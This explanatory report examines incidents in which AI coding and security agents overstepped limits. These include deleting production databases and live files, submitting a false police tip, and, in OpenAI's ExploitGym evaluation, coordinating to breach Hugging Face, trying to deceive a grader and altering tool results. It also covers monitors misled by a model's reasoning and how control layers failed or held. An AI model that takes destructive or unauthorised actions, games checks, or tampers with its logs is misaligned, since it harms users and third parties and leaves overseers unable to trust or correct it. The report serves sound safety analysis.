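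Researchers can also use resampling to test causes by editing the record before the rerun. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the record, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. One weakness of the method is that a Claude model simulated the tool outputs in the longer reruns. Another is that each rerun started partway through, so earlier bad behaviour in the transcript may have influenced what came next.

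### How repairs muddy the record

Self-correction makes logs harder to use, partly because of which runs researchers examine. Who&When contains only failed runs, and *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST only to failures. If an agent repairs an error and completes the task, neither analysis would cover its actions. For example, a run in which an agent used an administrator's credential without authorization to finish a nightly job would count as a success and be excluded. These studies therefore can't show how often agents exceed their authority while making repairs that work.

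Repairs can also destroy evidence. If the harness keeps only the latest attempt, a successful retry overwrites the error that prompted it. The nightly job's settings file would contain the right password by morning, with no sign that it had ever been wrong. An orchestrator that handles retries itself can record each attempt separately, whereas an agent that retries inside its own loop may report only a single success. A log that the harness only adds to, like the session log in Managed Agents, solves this problem for either arrangement.

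Failures are also harder to investigate when an agent can edit its own instructions or memory. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on Monday and rewrites its prompt on Tuesday to avoid repeating it. Rerunning the task on Wednesday tests the changed agent, so a good result is little evidence of what happened on Monday. Investigators need a copy of the prompt, memory and tools as they were during the failed run. The same is true of a coded controller whose rules have changed, but programmers routinely keep old versions of code and may not keep old versions of an agent's notes to itself.

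The agent can change during a single run. When a transcript gets too long, the harness may compact it, replacing older material with a shorter version. Anthropic paused the record of Mythos 5's incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never answered yes just before the second compaction, but did so about 40% of the time just after it.

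### Whether agents can explain themselves

An agent's account of its own reasons is often the easiest evidence to get, but the assessment gives good reason to treat it with caution. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it apparently believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

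The change came mainly from the Mythos 5 incident. The model was searching for a secret hidden in a practice system when a configuration error let it reach the real internet, where it uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Throughout, it wrote that the environment was simulated. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which classified 79% of them as probably from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this in three cases, about 1% of its actions.

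Follow-up questions didn't settle what the model believed. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read the reply. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time. Some of these answers must have been wrong, but the answers alone don't show which ones.

A bad explanation may also mislead a second model. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing was real. A lead model that reads a subagent's reasons along with its results could be misled in the same way, so it might do better to check the results first.

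Agents' explanations still have some value. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the record of actions has been more reliable. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent combined overreach with some deception, but no agent effectively erased evidence from its logs. This is only moderately reassuring, because an agent that succeeded in doing so would be less likely to appear on the list. Investigators should therefore check an agent's account, such as an apology for deleting a database, against the commands it ran.

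### Keeping a log and reading it

A complete log doesn't help until somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes several kinds of unwanted action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, but Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia Police Department identified itself as one of them.

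Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, though the page contained no such description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

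The police dated the tip to July 18. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police also had a copy, but the notification had gone to spam. Both organisations had held a record of the false statement for ten weeks without knowing it. *Anthropic's AI filed a fake murder tip with Philadelphia police* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that Anthropic told the police on October 7. Anthropic considers the impact of the cases in its report minimal, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

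The difficulty comes partly from the volume of logs. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed some that had internet access, so an incident from January 2026 came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Claude therefore read only about 2% of the transcripts, and the search relied on the filter to rule out the rest correctly.

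A central orchestrator could shorten the delay, since it reads its subagents' results as they arrive. In this case it might still have missed the problem, because the instructions allowed form submissions and a lead model working from the same instructions could easily have counted the tip as a completed task. A coded rule that flagged every form sent to an outside website would have caught the tip the same day, with or without an orchestrator, but someone would have had to read the flags.

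## Incident reports of agents whose repairs went too far

In the experiments described so far, a bad repair could do little lasting harm. Incident reports cover live systems, where a bad repair can stop a service for hours or delete a company's bookings. Most accounts come from the victim, a vendor or a journalist who interviewed them, and they tend to disagree about who was at fault. They disagree less about the basic facts, which are usually enough to consider whether a central orchestrator would have prevented the harm, or whether a narrower credential or a permission gate would have been enough without one.

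The cases below all began with a repair or clean-up. That excludes incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which began in a cybersecurity test.

In an early case from July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Madden (2026) puts it first in a list of similar deletions in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. An agent keeps its access during a freeze that exists only as an instruction.

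### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

In mid-December 2025, some customers in mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer for 13 hours. The tool shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, February 2026).

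Nobody has explained publicly what was wrong with the environment. A senior AWS employee said only that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Rebuilding from scratch is a common way to fix a broken test setup, and it is harmless if nobody is using the system.

Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. In this case the engineer's permissions were broader than Amazon expected. Two checks might have stopped the deletion. A second person would normally have had to approve the engineer's changes, but that requirement didn't apply here. By default, Kiro also requests its operator's approval before acting. Amazon hasn't explained whether the engineer gave that approval or had settings that let Kiro act without it.

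Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had prompted no customer inquiries. It didn't deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. The two accounts are compatible, since the agent could have chosen the deletion and the engineer's permissions could have allowed it. Amazon also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) accepts this but doubts that an engineer would scrap and rebuild an environment just to make a change.

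Employees also linked an earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon first told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier outage affected only an internal system, but Amazon hasn't described the outage.

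A lead model with the same permissions as Kiro could easily have chosen or approved the same rebuild. A coded controller would have prevented it only if its programmer had left environment deletion off the list of allowed repairs, and a programmer might well have included it. Under any of these arrangements, a role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and so would an enforced second approval if the reviewer had read the request properly.

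Amazon's own remedy was of this kind, making peer review mandatory for production access and adding staff training. It announced no change in how its agents are directed. Its retail business, which is separate from AWS, took a similar step in March. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the change followed a series of outages, and a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, and that Amazon said only one of the incidents had involved AI.

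### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

The PocketOS case closely resembles the nightly job with the outdated password. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent met a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

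Crane and Railway agree that the credential was a Railway token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Some retellings misidentify the token, including Smith's (2026) *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, which calls it an AWS key.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that this token covered Crane's whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or for a single project and environment. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limit on what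 it can do there, except in a sign-in system for third-party apps. If Crane needed to change domains on the live site, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the live volume.

Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation.

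The agent did have written rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent's request to Railway is better evidence of what happened. One of the rules the agent quoted covered only destructive commands in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, so a filter that enforced its exact wording would have let the deletion through.

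The damage was serious but mostly temporary. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to have been deleted too, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether the data could be recovered.

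Railway turned out to have disaster backups at another site too. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and said it had taken 30 minutes once the chief executive stepped in. A summary that stops at Crane's first post makes the loss look permanent. For example, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists significant data loss but does not mention the recovery.

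Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Both had reasons to blame others, since Crane had customers to answer to and had contacted lawyers, and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. Their admissions are therefore more convincing than their accusations. Abdelwahab admitted that the process for creating tokens steered users towards more access than they needed, and that the older route for programs lacked the 48-hour delay.

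An orchestrator would probably not have prevented this unless it had controlled the agent's tools. The agent had a command line and a working token, so it could have sent the request before reporting anything to a lead model. A coded rule that paged an engineer after a credential mismatch would have helped only if the agent had been unable to attempt a fix on its own.

A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, but Railway didn't offer one. Crane proposes requiring a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, which would probably have prevented it too. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. The delay might not have prevented an outage, but PocketOS could have undone the deletion as soon as someone noticed. Nobody has to judge a repair in advance, so the delay also helps against mistakes that no reviewer would spot.

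### A live database in place of a disposable one

The next case began when a developer who was reworking some pages of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database, hosted by Supabase, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems with the content and the schema, which is the structure of the database's tables. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) gives the date as July 28, 2026.

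The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay the project's earlier changes in a "shadow database", a disposable copy that Prisma first empties without a confirmation prompt. The agent ran a planning command, `prisma migrate diff`, with the production database's address in place of the shadow database's. Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of changes.

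The reset affected all 22 tables, including user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two disappeared because the outdated files didn't include them. Within minutes the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

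Antipov mainly blames the developer's decision to give the agent unrestricted access. Madden, who wrote about the case for Prisma's company blog, blames such deletions on the tools rather than the agents, and recommends a new version of Prisma without a shadow database. Blaming the tools helps Prisma promote the new version, but it also means admitting that the old one was at fault. Prisma had already warned users in its documentation not to give the main and shadow databases the same address, so the company knew that this mistake could erase everything.

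A permission prompt might not have helped, because `prisma migrate diff` appears only to compare two things. A person asked to approve it could have been misled, and so could a lead model, although either might have noticed the address. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* had already announced a safeguard that required explicit permission before an agent could run `prisma migrate reset`, but here the agent erased the database with a different command.

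A narrower credential would have worked better, without requiring an orchestrator. If the agent's database account had been able to read tables but not delete them, the command would have failed regardless of its name. A short check in the harness, which also needs no orchestrator, could have compared the two addresses and stopped the run if they matched.

Another incident shows why a coded controller isn't enough by itself. Wisp reports in *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* that it had restricted its automated production pipeline to two safe Prisma commands. The restriction didn't apply to a coding agent working outside the pipeline, which picked up the production database's address and password from a settings file. A Prisma command then wiped the database. Without that file, the same command would have reached a local database and done no damage.

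### 48,218 live files behind 614 links

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analysed historical data on stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) has the fullest account. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The developer had divided the work into 11 repair tasks, and the first 10 went well.

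The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions. Junctions look like folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted their contents. It removed about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

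The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. Many online commenters blamed the developer for not keeping a remote copy, which would have allowed recovery but not prevented the deletion. The whole account comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, and TechRadar rightly uses "allegedly" in its headline.

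If the account is accurate, a lead model would probably have approved the task. Clearing a test copy was within the agent's instructions, and the danger came from links that the agent would not have mentioned and that would not have appeared in a plan written in ordinary language. The ten earlier successes would only have made the eleventh task look safer. This is a problem for the otherwise sensible policy of giving an agent more autonomy after repeated successes, because a task can look like the earlier ones but affect much more.

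Running the agent under a restricted Windows account would have prevented the loss. If the account had let the agent write to the test folder but only read the live files, Windows would have enforced the developer's instruction to leave the originals alone, refusing the deletions even through a junction.

Other companies' agents have similar accidents. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a Codex clean-up step that was meant to delete a small temporary folder but apparently emptied the whole workspace. The poster suspects that the folder's name got lost as the command passed through several programs.

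An agent can also do its worst damage while correcting its own error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that wiped a user's home directory while trying to undo a mistake with a backup. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make things worse by acting further on its first mistake. Abdelwahab suggests that agents lack the human instinct to stop and ask for help. The Supabase and stock-options cases are counterexamples, since both agents reported the damage promptly, though too late to prevent it.

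### A permission gate that failed twice

Another July 2026 case is a warning against relying too heavily on permission gates. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a security blog post, describes an incident at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, India. Udaya Kumar P L, who directs its project to document ancient inscriptions, asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache. The agent was running Claude Fable 5 in a Linux environment on a Windows computer.

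The agent wrote a command to empty folders with names such as "cache", but used the wrong kind of quotation marks. As a result, the system replaced the folder's name with nothing before running the deletion. The command became `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything in the file system. The Windows drives were attached to the Linux environment, so the deletion spread to them.

Claude Code's safety classifier had allowed the command, whose text looked harmless. When the agent noticed that files were vanishing, it tried to stop the process, but the classifier blocked it twice. The deletion ran for about four minutes, until Udaya shut down the Linux environment by hand. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

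This account relies on the victim's report, and some of its technical explanation is doubtful. For example, the blog says the command had elevated privileges, but the command switched to the web server's account, which normally has limited privileges. But anyone who knows the Linux command line can verify the quoting error from the published command.

The case for a coded controller is stronger here than in the other incidents. Clearing a cache is routine, so a programmer could write and test the command once and have the controller run it every time, instead of having the agent compose a new deletion command for each clean-up. A controller with the authority to stop an agent's processes might also have ended the deletion sooner.

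A lead model would have been less useful, because it would have read the same harmless-looking text as the classifier. The society could have detached the Windows drives from the agent's environment without any orchestrator, so that the agent would still have made its mistake but could not have reached the archive.

### No count of the repairs that went well

These cases show that certain failures are possible, and often how they happened, but not how common they are, because nobody publishes a count of the repairs that agents completed without trouble. For example, 188 harmful repairs would be a failure rate of almost 2% if agents had made 10,000 repairs in total, but about 0.002% if they had made 10 million. A company might reasonably accept the lower rate for some kinds of work and refuse the higher one.

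The number 188 comes from Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the largest collection of such cases discussed here. Cyera, a security company, reviewed 7,246 public records of AI incidents and says it verified 344 cases of harm to organisations between September 2023 and May 2026. In the report, Cyera describes 188 of these as cases of AI systems causing direct harm without an outside attacker, but in a post for developers it describes the same 188 as the cases that "hit production". A case can easily meet one of these criteria but not the other.

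Neither criterion concerns repairs. Cyera's categories include data exposure, financial loss and escapes from test environments, so an unknown share of the 188 incidents involved an agent trying to fix something. Cyera also sells products that protect companies from AI agents, which gives it a reason to count generously. Its collection is useful for finding examples, but the total is not an estimate of risk.

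Surveys measure how many organisations have had incidents rather than what share of agents' tasks led to one. In a survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% of the organisations surveyed had seen AI agents exceed their intended permissions. In that figure, a company with one such case in a million tasks counts the same as a company with one in ten.

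Publicity also affects which cases become known. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and the one about the 48,218 files drew over 1,400 replies. Developers have little reason to post about an agent that fixes a password without trouble, and they can't post about a few corrupted records that nobody has noticed yet. Sudden, complete deletions are therefore probably overrepresented compared with silent failures. Large companies can also keep their incidents private. The public knows about Kiro's role in the Cost Explorer interruption only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

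The same selection makes it risky to compare models or companies. Claude models appear in most of the cases above, but this could be because many developers use them for this kind of work. Self-correcting agents are also hard to compare with central orchestration, because reports rarely include enough detail to tell whether an agent had a controller above it, and nobody knows how many agents work under each arrangement.

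Even basic details change as stories spread. The Financial Times described one outage in December and an earlier one, but The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* puts both in December. One report in the AI Incident Database dates the Supabase deletion to early August, although Antipov's article had already appeared on July 30. Neither error matters much, but an automated count of incidents could easily record one event as two.

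Better figures would have to come from organisations that can see their agents' successes as well as their failures. Amazon told the Financial Times it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't publish a comparison. It is well placed to make one, because it closely tracks how many of its developers use those tools and reviews operational failures even when they don't affect customers.

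## Reports on very large agent teams

A single agent did the damage in most of the incidents above, but two reports from 2026 describe groups of about a thousand. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began to work together without permission, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents under one lead had reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first group had coordinators too, and the second had several safeguards that didn't depend on its lead, so the two cases don't show that having a lead made the second group behave well.

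There are two main accounts of the July incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. OpenAI's own technical report also covers the months before the attack and the company's response, which were mostly outside METR's remit.

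### Tasks with no solution

In the ExploitGym evaluation, an agent receives a program with a known flaw. The agent must use only that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw can't be used this way. ExploitGym's makers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

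From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each in its own container without direct internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal package store, which let agents see traces of each other's activity. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for another way to succeed and realised that other agents were using it too.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had also switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the evaluation would measure the models' full ability. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy it and received a reward.

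Like the agent with the outdated password, an agent with an impossible task has failed and is looking for a repair. These agents should have reported that their tasks were broken, but they seem to have had no obvious way to do so. One agent that found evidence of a breach reasoned, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that the longer they could work, the more likely they were to join the message board. A smaller recovery budget would probably have kept some of them off it, but would also have made the evaluation less useful, because OpenAI wanted to know the most that the models could do.

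### From a request for help to a hierarchy

Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note in the package store asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues say the agents could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

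About ten hours after the first note, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent began assigning work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this agent "the new boss", but METR's figures suggest a looser arrangement. While it was active, the agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Other coordinators took over during the attack, and METR's analysis identified eleven important ones.

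Some agents had narrower roles. "Owners" ran particular projects. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources, such as placing a hold on a file or vetoing a plan. When the owner of a shared file went silent, another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. But coordination sometimes broke down, as it had in Anthropic's simulations of peers. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody answered. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

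These rules worked a little like human checkpoints, except that other agents did the checking. For example, an agent that had found email credentials considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use. The veto stopped the email, but the agents were also taking part in a much more serious intrusion.

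That intrusion began in earnest on July 11, after an agent found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What METR inferred about motive

Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for recruitment. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The motives are hard to separate because a record of another agent's attempt might reveal both the solution and how the scorer treated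 it.

In the same analysis, only 25 of the 100 agents cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. Most seem to have joined because the attack looked useful, so removing the coordinators might not have kept them out.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did, and some treated the message board as the proper authority.

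These findings are less certain than they look from the numbers. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to check its motive classifications in detail.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, because they expected the scorer to read it. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the alterations were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Either way, investigators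 can't simply trust an audit trail if the agent could interfere with the software that produced it.

### How long it took people to notice

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem well before they understood it. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.

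A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the package store. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It also blocked the flaw that agents had exploited and resumed the evaluations on July 7, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

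Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, two and a half of them inside its systems. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. On July 19, it received an alert about suspicious activity in its own infrastructure, and the next day it connected that activity to the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the delay as a week.

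OpenAI staff had therefore known about an agents' message board for more than three weeks. OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response didn't know about the board or the significance of the messages. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

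### One lead and 999 helpers

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A researcher and dozens of agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days.

Early attempts at that proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement breaks down into smaller ones. Agents could use it to find unproved statements that were ready to work on.

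Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. When about 100 agents shared a machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, a problem that a better lead would not have fixed. Anthropic gave each agent its own small virtual machine instead.

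The final arrangement had five main parts:

- **The hierarchy.** Anthropic told one lead to divide the problem and assign the pieces. It told the 999 helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear.
- **The shared database.** Agents used it to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.
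- **The sandboxes.** No agent had internet access. Each sandbox connected only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the database and the repository.
- **The classifier.** It checked every command and file edit before the action ran.
- **The later review.** A separate monitor went through all the team's actions.

The classifier served as the permission gate. A person could not have approved every command from 1,000 agents, or even read most of them.

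The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the September project and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, at a little under two million lines. Anthropic had given it 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved. Because of this head start, the shorter time doesn't show how much a team gains from being larger.

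The work also suited a large team unusually well. Helpers could prove separate statements in parallel, and each could check its proof in Lean before submitting it. Most companies don't have a verifier this reliable for the work they give to agents. The ExploitGym agents didn't have one, and they based much of their plan on a wrong guess about the scorer.

### What the contrast cannot prove

The two cases differ in almost every way that might matter for safety.

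| | OpenAI's evaluation | Anthropic's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into software, sometimes by an impossible route | Prove 60 statements that lead to a known theorem |
| Model | Mostly an internal research model trained for persistence | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Communication | Improvised by agents that were supposed to be isolated | A database and code repository supplied for the purpose |
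| Coordination | Several agents that took on the role themselves | One lead chosen by Anthropic |
| Internet access | Direct access blocked, but agents found another route | None |
| Check before each action | Usual safeguards switched off | Classifier on every command and file edit |
| Purpose | Measure the models' greatest hacking ability | Test whether a large team could finish a long project within safety limits |

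With only one case of each kind, nobody can tell which difference caused the outcome. The companies also had different reasons for publishing, since OpenAI had to explain a failure that harmed another company, while Anthropic chose to report a success with a model it sells.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers break-ins by Claude models, so this is not a comparison between a careless company and a careful one.

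The proof was also a mild test of containment. The agents already had Lean and its mathematical library in their sandboxes, so they had little reason to try to get out. A more informative test would be to give the same 1,000 agents a false statement to prove and a large budget, and see whether they report that it is false or look for a way to fool the grader.

A test OpenAI ran after the incident gives better evidence about one of the differences. It measured how often a model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the harness and system prompt used in OpenAI's products, the model did so less than 1% as often as with a simpler research prompt. The result is preliminary, and it doesn't separate the effects of the harness and the prompt. But it shows a large improvement is possible without adding an orchestrator.

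### Three meanings of central control

"Central control" can mean assigning the work, limiting what the agents' actions can affect, or being able to stop everything. A system may have any one of these without the other two.

The central orchestrators discussed so far mainly assign work and check it. The lead in the proof team had this role, and the coordinators in July had it less formally. Coordination made the July group more dangerous. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Assigning work centrally helps a team pursue whatever goal it has.

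The July group didn't depend on any particular coordinator either. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Activity dropped sharply, but the remaining agents found a new coordinator, and on July 13 they gained administrator access to the package store.

Sandboxes, gateways and narrow credentials limit what actions can reach, whether or not the team has a lead. OpenAI had such limits in July. Their weak point was the package store, which could fetch things from the internet and had flaws that nobody had yet discovered. Anthropic's gateway and database were shared services too, and a flaw in either might have had similar consequences. Martin accepts that no single layer is enough, and OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for the same reason.

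A limit that works on one agent may fail on a thousand. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. In July, one agent could find a credential, another could find a flaw, and hundreds more could use both within hours. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

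The ability to stop everything was the weakest of the three in July. OpenAI halted the active ExploitGym evaluations on July 20 but did not report until July 23 that all workloads using that family of research models had shut down. Six days later, it found another version still in use.

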